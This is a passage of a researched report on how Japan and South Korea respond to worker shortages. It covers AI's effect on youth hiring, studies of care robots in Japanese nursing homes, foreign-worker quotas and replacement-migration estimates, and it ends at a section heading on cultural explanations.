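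The Bank did not blame AI alone. Firms may have hired too many people after the pandemic and then cut back, and Korean employers had begun to prefer experienced recruits long before chatbots. In an earlier note, the Bank attributed 40% of the gap in regular employment between people in their twenties and those in their thirties to that preference, according to Asia Business Daily's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s*. The results also depend on the choice of industries. In another count, described in Asia Business Daily's *190,000 Youth Jobs Lost... Half from 'High AI Exposure' Sectors*, exposed sectors accounted for only about half of the losses.

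Low birth rates also complicate the figures. South Korea has fewer people in their twenties each year, so the number of young workers and their share of new hires would fall even if every young person's chances of finding work stayed the same. But this decline in the young population can't easily explain why the losses clustered in exposed industries, or why unemployment rose among graduates relative to others. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market* found little evidence so far that AI had reduced the total number of jobs in Korea or other member countries, although some groups had fared worse than others. The Korean data make it likely that AI has closed some entry-level posts to young people, but they aren't enough to work out how many of the 285,000 it accounts for.

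### Too many clerks and too few welders

Japan's economy ministry expects shortage and surplus to exist side by side. METI's projection assumes strong investment, wide use of AI and robots, and some retraining. Employment falls from 67.1 million in 2022 to about 63 million in 2040, and the country as a whole has roughly enough workers. They are in the wrong occupations, however:

| Occupation (millions of people) | Employed in 2022 | Needed in 2040 | Available in 2040 | Gap |
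|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 14.55 | 10.39 | 14.76 | +4.37 |
| Frontline, such as factory, building and service work | 36.37 | 32.83 | 30.23 | −2.60 |
| Professional and technical | 12.88 | 18.67 | 16.86 | −1.81 |
| AI and robot specialists (included in the row above) | 2.36 | 7.82 | 4.43 | −3.39 |

The ministry estimated demand from its scenario for each industry, and supply largely by extending past trends in what people study and which jobs they enter. The surplus of 4.37 million is therefore how many more people would be heading for clerical work than employers would need if those trends continued, not a forecast of how many clerks will be unemployed.

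Most of the adjustment could happen without dismissals. If clerical careers last about 40 years and clerks are spread evenly over all ages, some 6.5 million of the clerks working in 2022 will have retired by 2040. The number of posts would fall by only about 4.2 million, leaving room for roughly 2.3 million newcomers instead of 6.5 million. Japan would then repeat the Korean pattern on a larger scale, with few redundancies and far fewer openings for the young. METI also estimated that clerical demand would fall to 6.8 million if generative AI advanced faster. On the same rough arithmetic, retirements would then no longer cover the lost posts.

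Surplus clerks can't simply fill the vacancies. Greater Tokyo would have 1.93 million workers too many, most of them clerical, while Hokkaido would lack 410,000 people and the Tohoku region 530,000. An office worker from Tokyo would have to learn a trade, move north and perhaps accept lower pay. South Korea already has a similar mismatch. Its manufacturers look abroad for workers, yet the Bank of Korea classed 22.3% of people aged 20 to 34 (probably counting only those without jobs) as "resting" in 2025, up from 14.6% in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *More young Koreans opt out of labor market amid AI shift* (2026). "Resting" means not working, studying or looking for a job, without a specific reason such as illness or child care.

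Forecasters disagree about which trades will be short of workers, and their results can depend on whether they account for automation before or after calculating the shortage. Recruit Works expects Japan to lack almost a quarter of the drivers it needs, but METI projects a surplus of about 260,000 frontline workers in transport and postal services. METI had already subtracted work that AI and robots might take over, whereas Recruit Works calculated the shortage first and then presented thorough automation as a remedy.

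### A test for a vacated role

A vacated role is a post that is empty because its holder retired, died or left and no successor was found. Four questions help decide whether a machine has filled such a role or displaced someone.

Whether a machine fills a real vacancy depends on whether the employer advertised the post, what pay and conditions it offered, and who applied. A firm that stops recruiting because it expects a robot next year has created the vacancy itself. The offer should be compared with what similar work pays nearby and with the full cost of the machine, since an employer who can afford an expensive robot might also have been able to afford a better wage. Applicants include rejected beginners and foreigners whom the firm could legally have hired.

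The last question is who would have been hired without the machine. Nobody can observe that directly, but similar employers who did not automate provide a comparison. The machine probably displaced someone if those employers filled their posts after raising pay or training novices, but probably not if they closed routes or turned customers away.

The Hyundai assembly line clearly fails this test, because people hold those jobs and the company is still recruiting for them. A Korean firm that has given its junior programmers' work to an AI system probably fails too, if graduates were still applying. The night lorry route passes if other hauliers offered more and still found no drivers. That could change, though. A route with no applicants in 2026 might attract several by 2040, when Japan may have millions more people seeking clerical work than clerical jobs.

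## What happened when Japanese care homes bought robots?

Care homes resemble the night lorry route more than the Hyundai assembly line, because they have struggled for years to fill their posts. More than a decade ago, Japanese officials warned that the country would be short of about 380,000 care workers by 2025. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent health ministry projection of a shortage of 570,000 by 2040.

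Low pay is part of the reason. Care workers paid by the hour earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 63 yen more than the average minimum wage. The work is also hard on the body, and 14.3% of people who had left care jobs told the ministry that lower back pain was a reason. Homes can't easily raise pay because the state sets their fees, but they may be able to make the job physically easier.

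### The work and the machines

Many nursing home residents need help to get out of bed, wash, eat and use the toilet. Staff may have to lift a resident who can't stand about eight times a day. At night, a few workers look after many residents, some of whom may get up and fall.

Wearable supports take some of the strain when a worker lifts a resident, and free-standing lifting robots help move residents from bed to wheelchair. Monitoring systems use cameras or bed sensor pads to alert staff when a resident gets up or falls. Other machines help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet, and communication robots provide company or lead simple activities.

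Eggleston and colleagues found that 26% of the homes in their 2017 sample had at least one such machine, up from 17.6% of homes a year earlier:

| Part of the work | Homes with a machine for it, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Watching residents, especially at night | 14.9% |
| Lifting and transferring | 7.7% |
| Bathing | 2.9% |
| Conversation and company | 2.8% |
| Toileting | 0.5% |

The Japanese government defines a robot as a machine that senses, decides and acts physically, but its care robot category includes bed pads with sensors. A home "with robots" in these statistics was therefore more likely to have sensors than a machine with arms.

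### What the subsidy study found

From 2015, Japan's central government gave prefectures money they could spend on care robots, among other things. In 2017 a prefecture typically paid half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about US$1,000). Some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home, while others planned to subsidise none.

Eggleston and colleagues used these differences as an instrument, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did with past birth rates. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that can't recruit may be the most eager to buy them, which would make robots appear to reduce staffing. A prefecture's subsidy plan should avoid this problem if it affects staffing only by leading more homes to buy robots.

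The sample was 857 homes that answered a national survey in 2017, with an average of 42 care workers and eight nurses each. The effect of a robot is, in essence,

difference in staffing ÷ difference in the share of homes with robots

where both differences are those that go with a larger subsidy plan. Planning one subsidised robot for every two homes raised the share of homes with robots by about 21 percentage points. The published estimates imply that it also raised the number of care workers by about 6%, averaged over all homes, including those that bought nothing. Dividing 6% by 0.21 gives an effect of about 28% for the homes that bought a robot because of the subsidy.

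By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and all staff by 26%. The simple comparison had shown differences of only 4% to 7%. Eggleston and colleagues published the study in *Health Affairs Review* in August 2026. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from Shorenstein APARC, the lead author's research centre at Stanford, gives the same three figures as the May working paper.

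All of the growth was among non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of regular employees did not clearly change. The survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time workers would report one more employee but provide the same hours of care. Eggleston and colleagues accept that robots may have had no effect on full-time-equivalent staffing.

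In homes that bought robots because of the subsidy, care workers' wages did not clearly change, but nurses' monthly pay was about 24% lower. The researchers suspect that nurses worked fewer night shifts, for which they earn extra. Without data on hours, nobody can tell whether nurses gained free time they wanted or lost income they needed.

Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem, a large drop given that about a third of all managers called it one. Measured turnover fell too, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Revenue growth did not clearly change, which is unsurprising because long-stay homes are already 97% full.

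### How far to trust the numbers

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Eggleston and colleagues write that robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, from an average of about 12 per home. But their estimate is in logarithms, and taken literally it implies that the number nearly tripled. It seems unlikely that a few bed sensors could lead a home to hire more than 20 extra people, even part-time.

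The subsidy plans may also be a weaker instrument than they appear. Municipalities drew them up after asking nursing homes whether they intended to buy robots. If ambitious, growing homes asked for more subsidies, the plans would partly reflect the homes' own prospects. The researchers found no significant differences in labour market conditions between prefectures with and without subsidies, but a test on only 47 prefectures can miss important differences.

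The result also depends on the choice of statistical controls. Without an adjustment for how many residents each home has at each level of need, the estimated effect on care workers is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment is sensible, since residents largely determine how many staff a home needs, but a result this sensitive to one adjustment deserves caution.

An earlier summary of the project, for a seminar at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gave different findings. It reported that robots had little effect on overall staffing or wages, and that turnover of regular care workers rose. The researchers could not repeat the analysis with 2018 data because most prefectures had introduced subsidies by then, leaving too little variation for a comparison.

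### Better care, and some more falls

The same team ran its own surveys of nursing homes in 2020 and 2022, following homes over time and asking what the robots did. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; published in *Labour Economics* in 2025) reports the results. The team had no natural experiment, so the results are associations.

The effects were much smaller. According to a brief by the researchers for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, a home with 10% more robots had 0.24% more staff. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number went with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. That is a more plausible estimate of what a set of sensors might do, though it isn't the same measure as the effect of buying a first robot. Staff in homes that added robots also quit less often.

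Residents appeared to do better as well. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less and had fewer bed sores, which develop when staff don't turn a bedridden person often enough. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a commentary from another American think tank, reported a 26% drop in bed sores and a 7% drop in night-time accidents. However, robots that help residents move about by themselves were associated with more falls. This may be partly because frail people who walk more on their own have more chances to fall.

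Good management could account for some of these gains. In the 2017 sample, 59% of homes with robots were improving wages to keep staff, compared with 45% of those without, and homes with robots more often had a personnel manager. Residents of well-managed homes may get fewer bed sores whether or not the home uses sensors.

### Robots that needed looking after

The anthropologist James Wright saw much less success. In an article for MIT Technology Review (2023), he described more than 18 months of fieldwork in Japan since 2016, including seven months at a nursing home before, during and after its trials of three robots. Hug was a lifting robot, Paro was a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound, and Pepper was a humanoid meant to help with recreation. In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation about his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, he described the attempts to introduce the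 robots as failures.

The home's director concluded that none of the three robots saved enough labour. Staff had to move each one, clean it, start it, explain it repeatedly to residents, watch it during use and put it away afterwards. Wright wrote that the robots "themselves required care", in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of Wright's book, adds that the robots undermined the most meaningful moments of the job and were eventually returned.

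A lifting robot can protect workers' backs but take more staff time than lifting by hand. For example, two workers might lift a resident by hand in two minutes, using four minutes of staff time. With the robot, one worker could do it alone but might need six minutes, because she has to fetch the machine and position the resident. Over eight lifts a day, the home would use 48 minutes of staff time instead of 32. The robot may still be worth having if the worker would otherwise injure her back and quit, but it won't relieve an immediate staff shortage.

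Eggleston and colleagues describe a government pilot in 40 nursing homes that had similar results. Staff said free-standing lifting machines took time to use but made transfers safer and improved communication with residents. Monitoring systems sometimes let one worker do what had taken several, yet managers did not report that the work took less time.

Wright also cites evidence that homes often use their robots briefly and then lock them in a cupboard. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 elder-care institutions, only about 10% had introduced a robot. Much of the gap between that figure and the 26% in Eggleston's sample could be due to the surveys covering different kinds of institutions. Hers covered only nursing homes, where residents need the most help, whereas surveys of the whole sector usually include day centres and services for people living at home.

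### Why both accounts can be right

Wright's home tested a lifting robot, a robotic seal and the humanoid Pepper, while the most common machines in the statistical studies were monitors. A bed sensor stays in place and doesn't have to be explained each time a resident goes to sleep. Pepper could hold an exercise session only if somebody set it up and stayed with the group. The second survey found its clearest staffing gains with monitoring robots, so Wright's findings and the statistical studies disagree less than they first appear to.

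The studies also counted different things. Eggleston and colleagues counted staff, but a home may need more staff because its robots create work, so an increase in staff doesn't show that the robots made the job easier. The improvement in retention is better evidence of that, since people are unlikely to stay longer in a job that has become harder.

Averages can hide failures like the one Wright saw, and a single survey may miss them. A home that returned its robots might report having none, while one that keeps a robot unused in a cupboard might count as a user. The people who answer such surveys also often don't operate the robots themselves. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey of workers who had used monitoring robots, 42% said the robots reduced their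 psychological burden. The questions were not identical, but managers seem more enthusiastic than staff.

Wright followed trials in one home, so his fieldwork can't establish how often robots fail across Japan. It does explain how a machine that works as designed can still be a poor purchase, which staff numbers alone can't explain. The evidence that sensors save trouble is reasonably consistent across the later surveys, although the estimated 28% rise in care workers is probably too high.

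### From trials to daily use

Some lifting aids have become routine. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* examined two Japanese nursing homes whose staff had used wearable supports every day for more than two years. The researchers chose these homes because they were regular users, so the study doesn't measure how common such lasting use is.

Monitoring has spread further and become more elaborate. Newer systems combine bed sensors with AI that looks for signs of danger and helps staff organise their rounds. A 2026 study by Tosaka and colleagues, which Eggleston's team discusses, found that care robots were most common in large organisations with other modern equipment, younger workers and someone in charge of personnel. Homes with the worst shortages may lack the staff to choose and install a system and train everyone to use it.

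Humanoid robots are still at the trial stage. *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a hospital in Nagoya tested the D1, a wheeled humanoid from the Japanese start-up Zeals, in late August 2026. The robot guided visitors and cleared tables in the dining room. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) names the hospital as Juko Osu Hospital. The D1 is 129 centimetres tall and can lift at most five kilograms with each arm, so it can carry a tray of dishes but cannot lift a patient.

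The D1 costs from 5 million yen, about 18 months of a care worker's average pay in 2017. Even if it ran all day, it would replace only a small part of what that worker does. Zeals plans to build 100 of them by March 2027 and collect 10,000 hours of operation, or about 100 hours per robot. At this stage the hospital is contributing at least as much to the robot's development as it gets in help. The company's head, Masahiro Shimizu, said Zeals needed to gather training data and make sure the robot was useful in real surroundings.

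Private care companies are also investing in robots. In October 2026, Charm Care, which runs homes for older people, agreed to buy 300 million yen of shares in the robot maker donut robotics, according to the company press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026). The two firms have experimented with humanoid robots since July. The announcement is evidence of commercial interest, but we can't tell from a seller's press release whether the robots help.

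South Korea is at an earlier stage. Eggleston and colleagues compare its present use of care robots with Japan's in 2017. They also cite the Korea Immigration Service Foundation, which forecasts a substantial shortage of care workers by 2028. Korean homes could start with the machines that have lasted in Japan instead of repeating the trials with Pepper.

### What staff have handed over

Japanese care workers have handed over part of the job of watching residents at night to monitoring robots. In the government survey, 32% of workers who had used the robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Sensors replace some of the rounds on which a worker would find everyone asleep. When someone has fallen, a worker still has to go in and decide whether to call a nurse.

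In some homes, a machine now bears part of the weight when a resident is lifted, while a worker positions the resident, reassures them and watches for pain. Robots had barely changed bathing and toileting by 2017, and technical difficulty is only one obstacle. A review cited by Eggleston and colleagues found that nursing staff welcomed robots for heavy or indirect work but worried about machines taking over bathing, feeding, companionship and emotional support. Lee and colleagues found that where robots did more of the other tasks, care workers shifted their effort towards this "human touch" work.

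So far, machines have taken over tasks within care jobs but hardly any whole jobs. Installing sensors doesn't fill the post of a care worker who has retired, although it may help the remaining staff cope better or stay longer. Homes that can't find enough Japanese applicants also recruit abroad, and in 2017 homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign workers.

Staffing law limits how far a home could cut its workforce even if the machines improved. Japanese nursing homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. The average long-stay home in the 2017 survey had one for every 1.2 residents, although that figure counts each part-timer as a full worker and may include staff who also serve day centres. Most homes evidently exceed the minimum, so relaxing the rule for those that use technology would not by itself let the average home manage with fewer staff.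 The change would matter most to homes already close to the limit, where one resignation can force a manager to turn new residents away.

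## Are robots being chosen instead of immigrants?

A care home that can't find staff in Japan can recruit them from Vietnam or Myanmar, and a country short of workers can do the same. People therefore often treat robots and immigrants as alternatives, and think Japan prefers robots because it doesn't want many foreigners.

Some economists think this preference could work out well. In *Managing Japan's Shrinking Labor Force With AI and Robots*, Schneider, Hong and Le (2018) wrote that limited immigration and a shrinking workforce give Japan a powerful incentive to automate. International Monetary Fund staff simulated automation across the G20 economies and found that it risked lowering workers' share of income and raising inequality. In a simulation of Japan alone, however, even machines that could fully replace workers might raise wages and growth, because the workforce was already shrinking.

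Others reject the choice between robots and immigrants. Korekawa Yu, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, noted in 2022 that most debates in Japan were only about whether to accept foreign workers. He wanted the country to combine immigration with higher productivity and more work for women and older people, according to *Toward an Inclusive Society* (2022), a report by the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), the state's aid agency. Recent policy in both Japan and South Korea looks more like this combination than like a choice of robots over people.

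### Japan is expanding both

Japan had 2,571,037 foreign workers in October 2025, 11.7% more than a year earlier and a record for the thirteenth year running, according to Jiji Press's *Foreign Workers in Japan Hit Record 2.57 M* (2026). The number has more than tripled since 2014, when it was 788,000 according to Cebu Daily News' *Japan records biggest jump in foreign workers*. Over the same period, ministries drew up one robot plan after another. Foreigners still make up only about 3.8% of the workforce. Nearly a quarter of them work in manufacturing, according to *Japan's Foreign Workforce Rises to Record 2.6 Million*, so they often work in the same industries as the robots.

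Japan's main visa for trades that lack workers is the Specified Skilled Worker status, introduced in 2019. It has two levels. Workers at the first level can stay for up to five years. Those at the second, who need more advanced skills, can renew without limit and bring a spouse and children. In June 2026 there were 425,961 people at the first level and only 18,295 at the second, according to *Moving to Japan costs more, but foreign workers are still in demand*.

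Japan also takes in technical interns, officially to train them. Critics have long accused this programme of supplying cheap labour and allowing human rights violations. A new scheme, Employment for Skill Development, will replace it in April 2027. Lokmat Times' *Japan to overhaul foreign labor system with new 426,000 worker cap* (2025) reported that the new scheme will encourage trainees to move to Specified Skilled Worker status after three years.

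In January 2026 the government set limits for both schemes until the end of fiscal 2028, in March 2029. It will accept up to 805,700 first-level skilled workers and 426,200 trainees, or 1,231,900 people in all. Jiji Press's *Japan to Accept Up to 1.23 M. Foreign Workers through FY 2028* (2026) explains how officials calculated the limit for each field:

limit = workers needed − workers found in Japan − savings from higher productivity

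Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field needs 100,000 more workers, expects to find 45,000 in Japan, and expects machines and software to do the work of another 30,000. The limit on foreign workers is then 25,000. If the machines and software do the work of only 20,000 people, 10,000 posts stay empty unless the government raises the limit.

*Japan eyes capping foreign workers at 426,000 under new training system* (The Star, 2025) reports that Japan's government had planned in 2024 for 820,000 skilled foreign workers, then lowered the figure because it expected digital technology to raise productivity. This calculation treats machines and migrants as one-for-one substitutes. The cut was less than 2%, but the productivity gains that officials had already assumed in 2024 may have kept out more people than the cut did.

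The limits have begun to restrict hiring in some trades. Restaurants and other food services were allowed about 50,000 skilled foreign workers, and the government stopped new admissions on 13 April 2026 as the total approached that number. CNA's *Japan halts new foreign worker intake for food services as quota nears* quotes a restaurant operator in the mountain town of Takayama who wanted different limits for cities and the countryside. Hospitals and homes for the elderly also complained, because their kitchen staff counted as restaurant workers.

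The government now proposes to admit such cooks again from April 2027 by moving them to the food manufacturing category, according to Último Segundo's *Japão quer retomar admissão de trabalhadores estrangeiros em 2028* (2026). It would also move 20,000 care places from the new training scheme to the skilled worker scheme, raising the limit for skilled care workers from 126,900 to 146,900 and cutting the limit for trainees from 33,800 to 13,800. Care had 81,436 skilled foreign workers by the end of July. The overall limit would stay the same, so care homes would get workers sooner or on a different visa, but would not get more workers in total.

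Japan does not limit its total foreign population, but it may start to. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has promised a basic policy on foreign residents by March 2027, and a government working group is considering limits tied to the size of the population, according to Último Segundo's *Japão define nova política para estrangeiros até março de 2027* (2026). A low limit would make robots an alternative to immigrants, as many people believe they already are. So far, Japan has mostly used machines to reduce the number of additional immigrants it thinks it needs.

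### Korea's falling quotas and record numbers

South Korea's main scheme for manual workers is the Employment Permit System, under which small and medium-sized firms can hire foreigners if they have failed to find workers locally. The government sets a quota for new permits each year. The Korea Times' *Number of foreign workers under Employment Permit System hits record high* (2026) gives both the quotas and the number of workers in the country:

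| Year | Quota for new permits | Workers in the country |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69,000 | 203,121 |
| 2023 | 120,000 | 247,191 |
| 2024 | 165,000 | 271,925 |
| 2025 | 130,000 | 282,839 |
| 2026 | 80,000 | 287,424 (July) |

The total can rise while the quota falls because permits last for several years. If 80,000 workers arrive and 70,000 leave, the total grows by 10,000.

Employers weren't using all the places they had, so the quota cuts weren't necessarily a decision to rely on robots. By the end of November, the authorities had issued only 48,668 of the 130,000 permits for 2025, according to CESLAM's *Korea downsizes its welcome mat for migrant workers* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *80,000 Foreign Workers to Be Introduced Next Year* (2025) reports the government's explanation that firms had met the demand left over from the pandemic and that factories and building sites had fewer vacancies.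 Robots may have filled some of those vacancies, but a weak economy would also reduce them.

Other routes remain open to foreign workers. The 2026 plans included 109,000 seasonal workers, according to *South Korea* (2025), a summary by the law firm BAL. In June the government raised the cap on skilled foreigners at farms and fisheries from 30% to 50% of the workforce. The labour ministry is also discussing longer stays, which Naeil Shinmun's *Ministry of Employment Revises Foreign Worker System* (2026) described as a move away from treating foreign workers as "temporary replacements".

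About 80% of workers under the permit system are in manufacturing, and Korean manufacturing has the highest robot density in the world. These workers may be mainly in small firms that can't afford robots, while the robots are in large car and electronics plants. Even so, a country can lead the world in factory robots and still depend on foreign factory workers.

### How many immigrants would it take?

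Immigration could replace all of the missing workers in theory. The best-known attempt to work out the numbers is the United Nations Population Division's *Replacement Migration*, published in 2000. It compared six scenarios for eight countries. The first was the UN's ordinary forecast, and the second was the same forecast without any migration. The other four asked how many people would have to move to a country to keep some feature of its population from declining:

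| What immigration must achieve | Japan, 2000–2050 | South Korea, 2000–2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the total population at its peak | 17.1 million | 1.5 million |
| Hold the working-age population at its peak | 32.3 million | 6.4 million |
| Keep at least 3 people of working age per person aged 65 or over | 94.8 million | 11.6 million |
| Keep that ratio at its 1995 level | 524 million | 5.1 billion |

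South Korea would need almost as many immigrants in the last scenario as there were people on Earth in 2000. The UN itself called such results "totally unrealistic". They come from the ratio in the starting year. In 1995 South Korea was still a young country, with 12.6 people of working age for each older person. To restore that ratio in 2050 alone, it would need

immigrants = R × O − W

where R is the desired ratio, O is the number of people aged 65 or over, and W is the working-age population without immigration. With the UN's forecasts, that is 12.6 × 12.8 million − 30.7 million, or about 131 million people.

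The other five billion are needed because immigrants grow old too. A woman who arrives in 2005 at age 30 turns 65 in 2040. She then no longer counts as a worker, and the scenario requires 12.6 more workers to balance her, who will also age. In the last 25 years of the scenario, South Korea would admit an average of 190 million people a year.

The UN's less extreme scenarios are more useful. If Japan had used immigration to keep its working-age population steady, immigrants arriving after 1995 and their descendants would have made up 30% of the population by 2050. Keeping only the total population steady would have made their share 18%. For South Korea, the shares were 14% and 3%. The Korean figures are now too low because the UN assumed birth rates well above the current level, which is less than one child per woman.

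Immigration to Japan has grown more than readers of the UN study might have expected in 2000. The United Nations Population Division recorded a net inflow of 38,000 people in 1998. It calculated that between 2025 and 2050 Japan would need 464,000 a year to keep its total population steady, or 679,000 a year to keep its working-age population steady. In 2025 the number of foreign residents grew by nearly 10%, or roughly 360,000, to 4.13 million. That increase is far closer to the UN's figures than anything Japan had experienced by 2000, though it isn't quite the same measure as net migration.

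Immigration policy could aim for a steady number of births each year rather than a fixed ratio of workers to older people. McDonald and Hosseini-Chavoshi (2022), in *What Level of Migration Is Required to Achieve Zero Population Growth*, calculated how much immigration this would take in six countries, including Japan and South Korea. A population with steady births eventually stops shrinking, and it doesn't need ever more immigrants to support the earlier ones. Later retirement would also help. The UN estimated that Japan could have kept its 1995 ratio of workers to older people without any immigrants if people counted as working-age until 77, though few people in their mid-seventies could do work that involves lifting nursing home residents.

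### JICA's estimate for 2040

JICA estimated that Japan would need 6.74 million foreign workers by 2040, about four times the number in 2020, to meet the government's target of 1.24% economic growth a year. This estimate already assumed that investment in automation would increase the country's stock of equipment and other capital by 1% a year. Without that investment, Japan would need 21 million foreign workers, Rappler reported.

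On these assumptions, investment in machines takes the place of about 14 million immigrants, but Japan still needs nearly seven million. The result depends on a growth target that the think tanks involved considered optimistic. If the government accepted slower growth, Japan would need fewer machines and fewer immigrants.

Japan may also fail to attract the foreign workers it wants. JICA's researchers estimated in 2022 that it would be 420,000 short in 2040. In 2024 they raised the estimate to almost one million, with 5.91 million foreigners working in Japan by then, according to The Japan Times (2024). The gap widened mainly because of slower economic growth in countries such as Vietnam, Myanmar and Cambodia, which presumably leaves fewer people with the money to move abroad.

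The number of foreign workers has since grown faster than this forecast requires. Going from 2.57 million in 2025 to 5.91 million in 2040 takes growth of a little under 6% a year, about half the latest rate. Sustaining that for 15 years may be harder, because the countries that send workers are changing too. For many years China, the second-largest source of foreign workers in Japan, has had too few births to replace its population, and other source countries may follow. These countries could then need their young people at home, or compete with Japan for workers from elsewhere. The risk that fewer workers will come is one of the better arguments for developing robots even in a country that welcomes immigrants.

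### When the United States sent its farm workers home

American farms provide evidence that employers replace missing immigrants with machines. Between 1942 and 1964, agreements with Mexico let US employers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, on short contracts. By the later years almost half a million came each season, nearly all to work on farms. President Kennedy's administration believed the braceros held down American farm workers' wages and began to restrict the programme in 1962. President Johnson's administration ended it on 31 December 1964.

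In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2017), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2018, Clemens, Lewis and Postel examined whether American workers benefited. They used archival records of where the braceros had worked to measure how much labour each state lost. They then compared changes in farm wages and employment before and after 1964 in states that had used many braceros and states that had used none. Anything that affected farms nationwide, such as inflation, should affect both groups and drop out of the comparison.

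The most affected states lost about a third of their hired seasonal workers, yet farm wages and employment there changed much as they did in states that lost none. In the first years after 1964, farmers replaced few of the braceros with Americans, unauthorised Mexicans or workers from other countries. Instead, they adopted labour-saving methods where these existed, and otherwise changed which crops they grew.

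Officials had credited the policy with raising wages because pay rose in states such as California in 1965. But pay also rose in states that had never used braceros. Clemens and colleagues couldn't show that the policy's effect on wages was exactly zero, but they could rule out the increase that their model predicted for farms that couldn't change their technology or crops.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model helps explain this result. Keeping out foreign workers can raise local pay only until a machine costs less than a worker. After that, employers respond to further shortages by adding machines instead of raising wages. Where a cheap machine already exists, local workers gain little from immigration limits.

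A farmer without pickers can grow something else, but a nursing home can't easily switch to residents who need less care, and no machine can yet wash and dress the frail ones. If Japan admitted fewer care workers, homes would probably have to pay more or take in fewer residents, at least for some years. In 2017, homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign workers, so robots and foreign workers don't seem to compete much there at present.

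### What immigrants do besides work

A robot and an immigrant may produce the same output but affect the country differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory can hire a worker from Indonesia or lease a robot to do the same job, and that either would cost 3 million yen a year. The worker pays 600,000 yen in taxes and social insurance, sends 500,000 yen to her family, and spends most of the rest on rent, food and clothes in the town where she works. The money for the robot goes to its maker, the leasing company and the electricity supplier. Some of it becomes wages and taxes too, but perhaps in another city or country.

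If the robot is cheaper, the factory's owners keep the difference. Customers may benefit through lower prices, and retirees may own some of the shares through pension funds. But people who own little have less claim on a robot's income than on wages. The IMF simulations suggest that rising wages could prevent much of this problem in Japan, although Schneider and colleagues warned of a divide between workers trained to use the new machines and everyone else.

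Immigrants also grow old, draw pensions and need care. Robots don't, so using them avoids the problem behind the estimate that South Korea would need five billion immigrants. But immigrants can have children who later work and pay taxes, and immigrants who become citizens can vote and run for office. A town that fills its vacancies with immigrants may still have a school, a volunteer fire brigade and a contested election in 2050, while one that fills them with robots may keep its factory open but continue to lose people.

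That comparison assumes that immigrants are allowed to settle. Most people on Japan's skilled worker visa are at the first level, and only the second lets them bring their families or stay indefinitely. They pay taxes and shop, but the rules discourage them from raising children in Japan or becoming citizens. Such schemes bring in labour while limiting much of what distinguishes immigrants from machines. Japan does have other routes to settlement, and about 947,000 foreign residents had permanent residence at the end of 2025, according to Japan Today's *Japan to require language proficiency proof for engineer, specialist in humanities visa*. The government has since raised the fee for permanent residence from 10,000 to 200,000 yen.

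### Fairness, exploitation and cohesion

When a robot takes a job in Japan that a migrant would have filled, the migrant misses out on better pay, and relatives miss out on the share of the wages they would have received. Clemens and colleagues cite research finding that the bracero programme increased remittances to Mexico and investment in education and skills there. Counting only the effects on residents of Japan and Korea leaves out these losses.

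Supporters of robots can reply that the jobs on offer are often bad, and that robots can't suffer the mistreatment that immigrant workers do. According to the OECD, South Korea's former trainee scheme left workers in debt to middlemen and open to exploitation by employers, and many overstayed their visas. The government decided in 2003 to phase it out and introduced the Employment Permit System the next year. But if workers are mistreated because they depend on a single employer, letting them change jobs would help them more than keeping them out. EIG Law's *South Korea Raises Hiring Cap for Skilled Foreign Workers in Rural Areas* (2026) reported that the country's new rules for 2026 include more protection for people who have to leave an employer over unfair treatment such as unpaid wages.

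Exploitation can also delay automation. An employer who can hold wages down because workers aren't free to leave has less reason to buy a machine. Better rights for migrants could therefore lead employers to use more robots.

The cohesion argument is about how quickly a society can absorb newcomers. Sohei Kamiya, who leads the populist party Sanseito, told parliament in 2025 that Japan should curb and strictly regulate immigration "to maintain our nation's culture, customs and public safety", according to Qazinform's *Japan PM vows to properly manage systems to accept foreign workers*. Foreigners made up only about 3.5% of Japan's population at the end of 2025, but their share was already above 10% in 27 municipalities. Official forecasters expect the national share to pass 10% by 2070.

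Machines can relieve some of this pressure by giving schools, landlords and language teachers more time to adjust, but they can't decide how many foreigners Japanese people are willing to live with. In a Jiji Press poll published in August 2026, support for accepting more foreign workers had fallen below 60%, and more than a third of respondents opposed it.

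## Does Japanese culture explain the turn to robots?

Unease about foreigners is one cultural explanation for Japan's interest in robots. A more popular one is that Japanese people like robots, or at least don't fear them the way Europeans and Americans do. Writers usually trace this attitude to Japanese religion and to comics with friendly robot heroes.

The answer matters to other ageing countries. Italy or Germany can learn little from Japan if it automates because of its religion and comics. But if it automates because workers are scarce and its firms and ministries want robots, other countries will probably face similar choices.

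### The case for an affinity with robots

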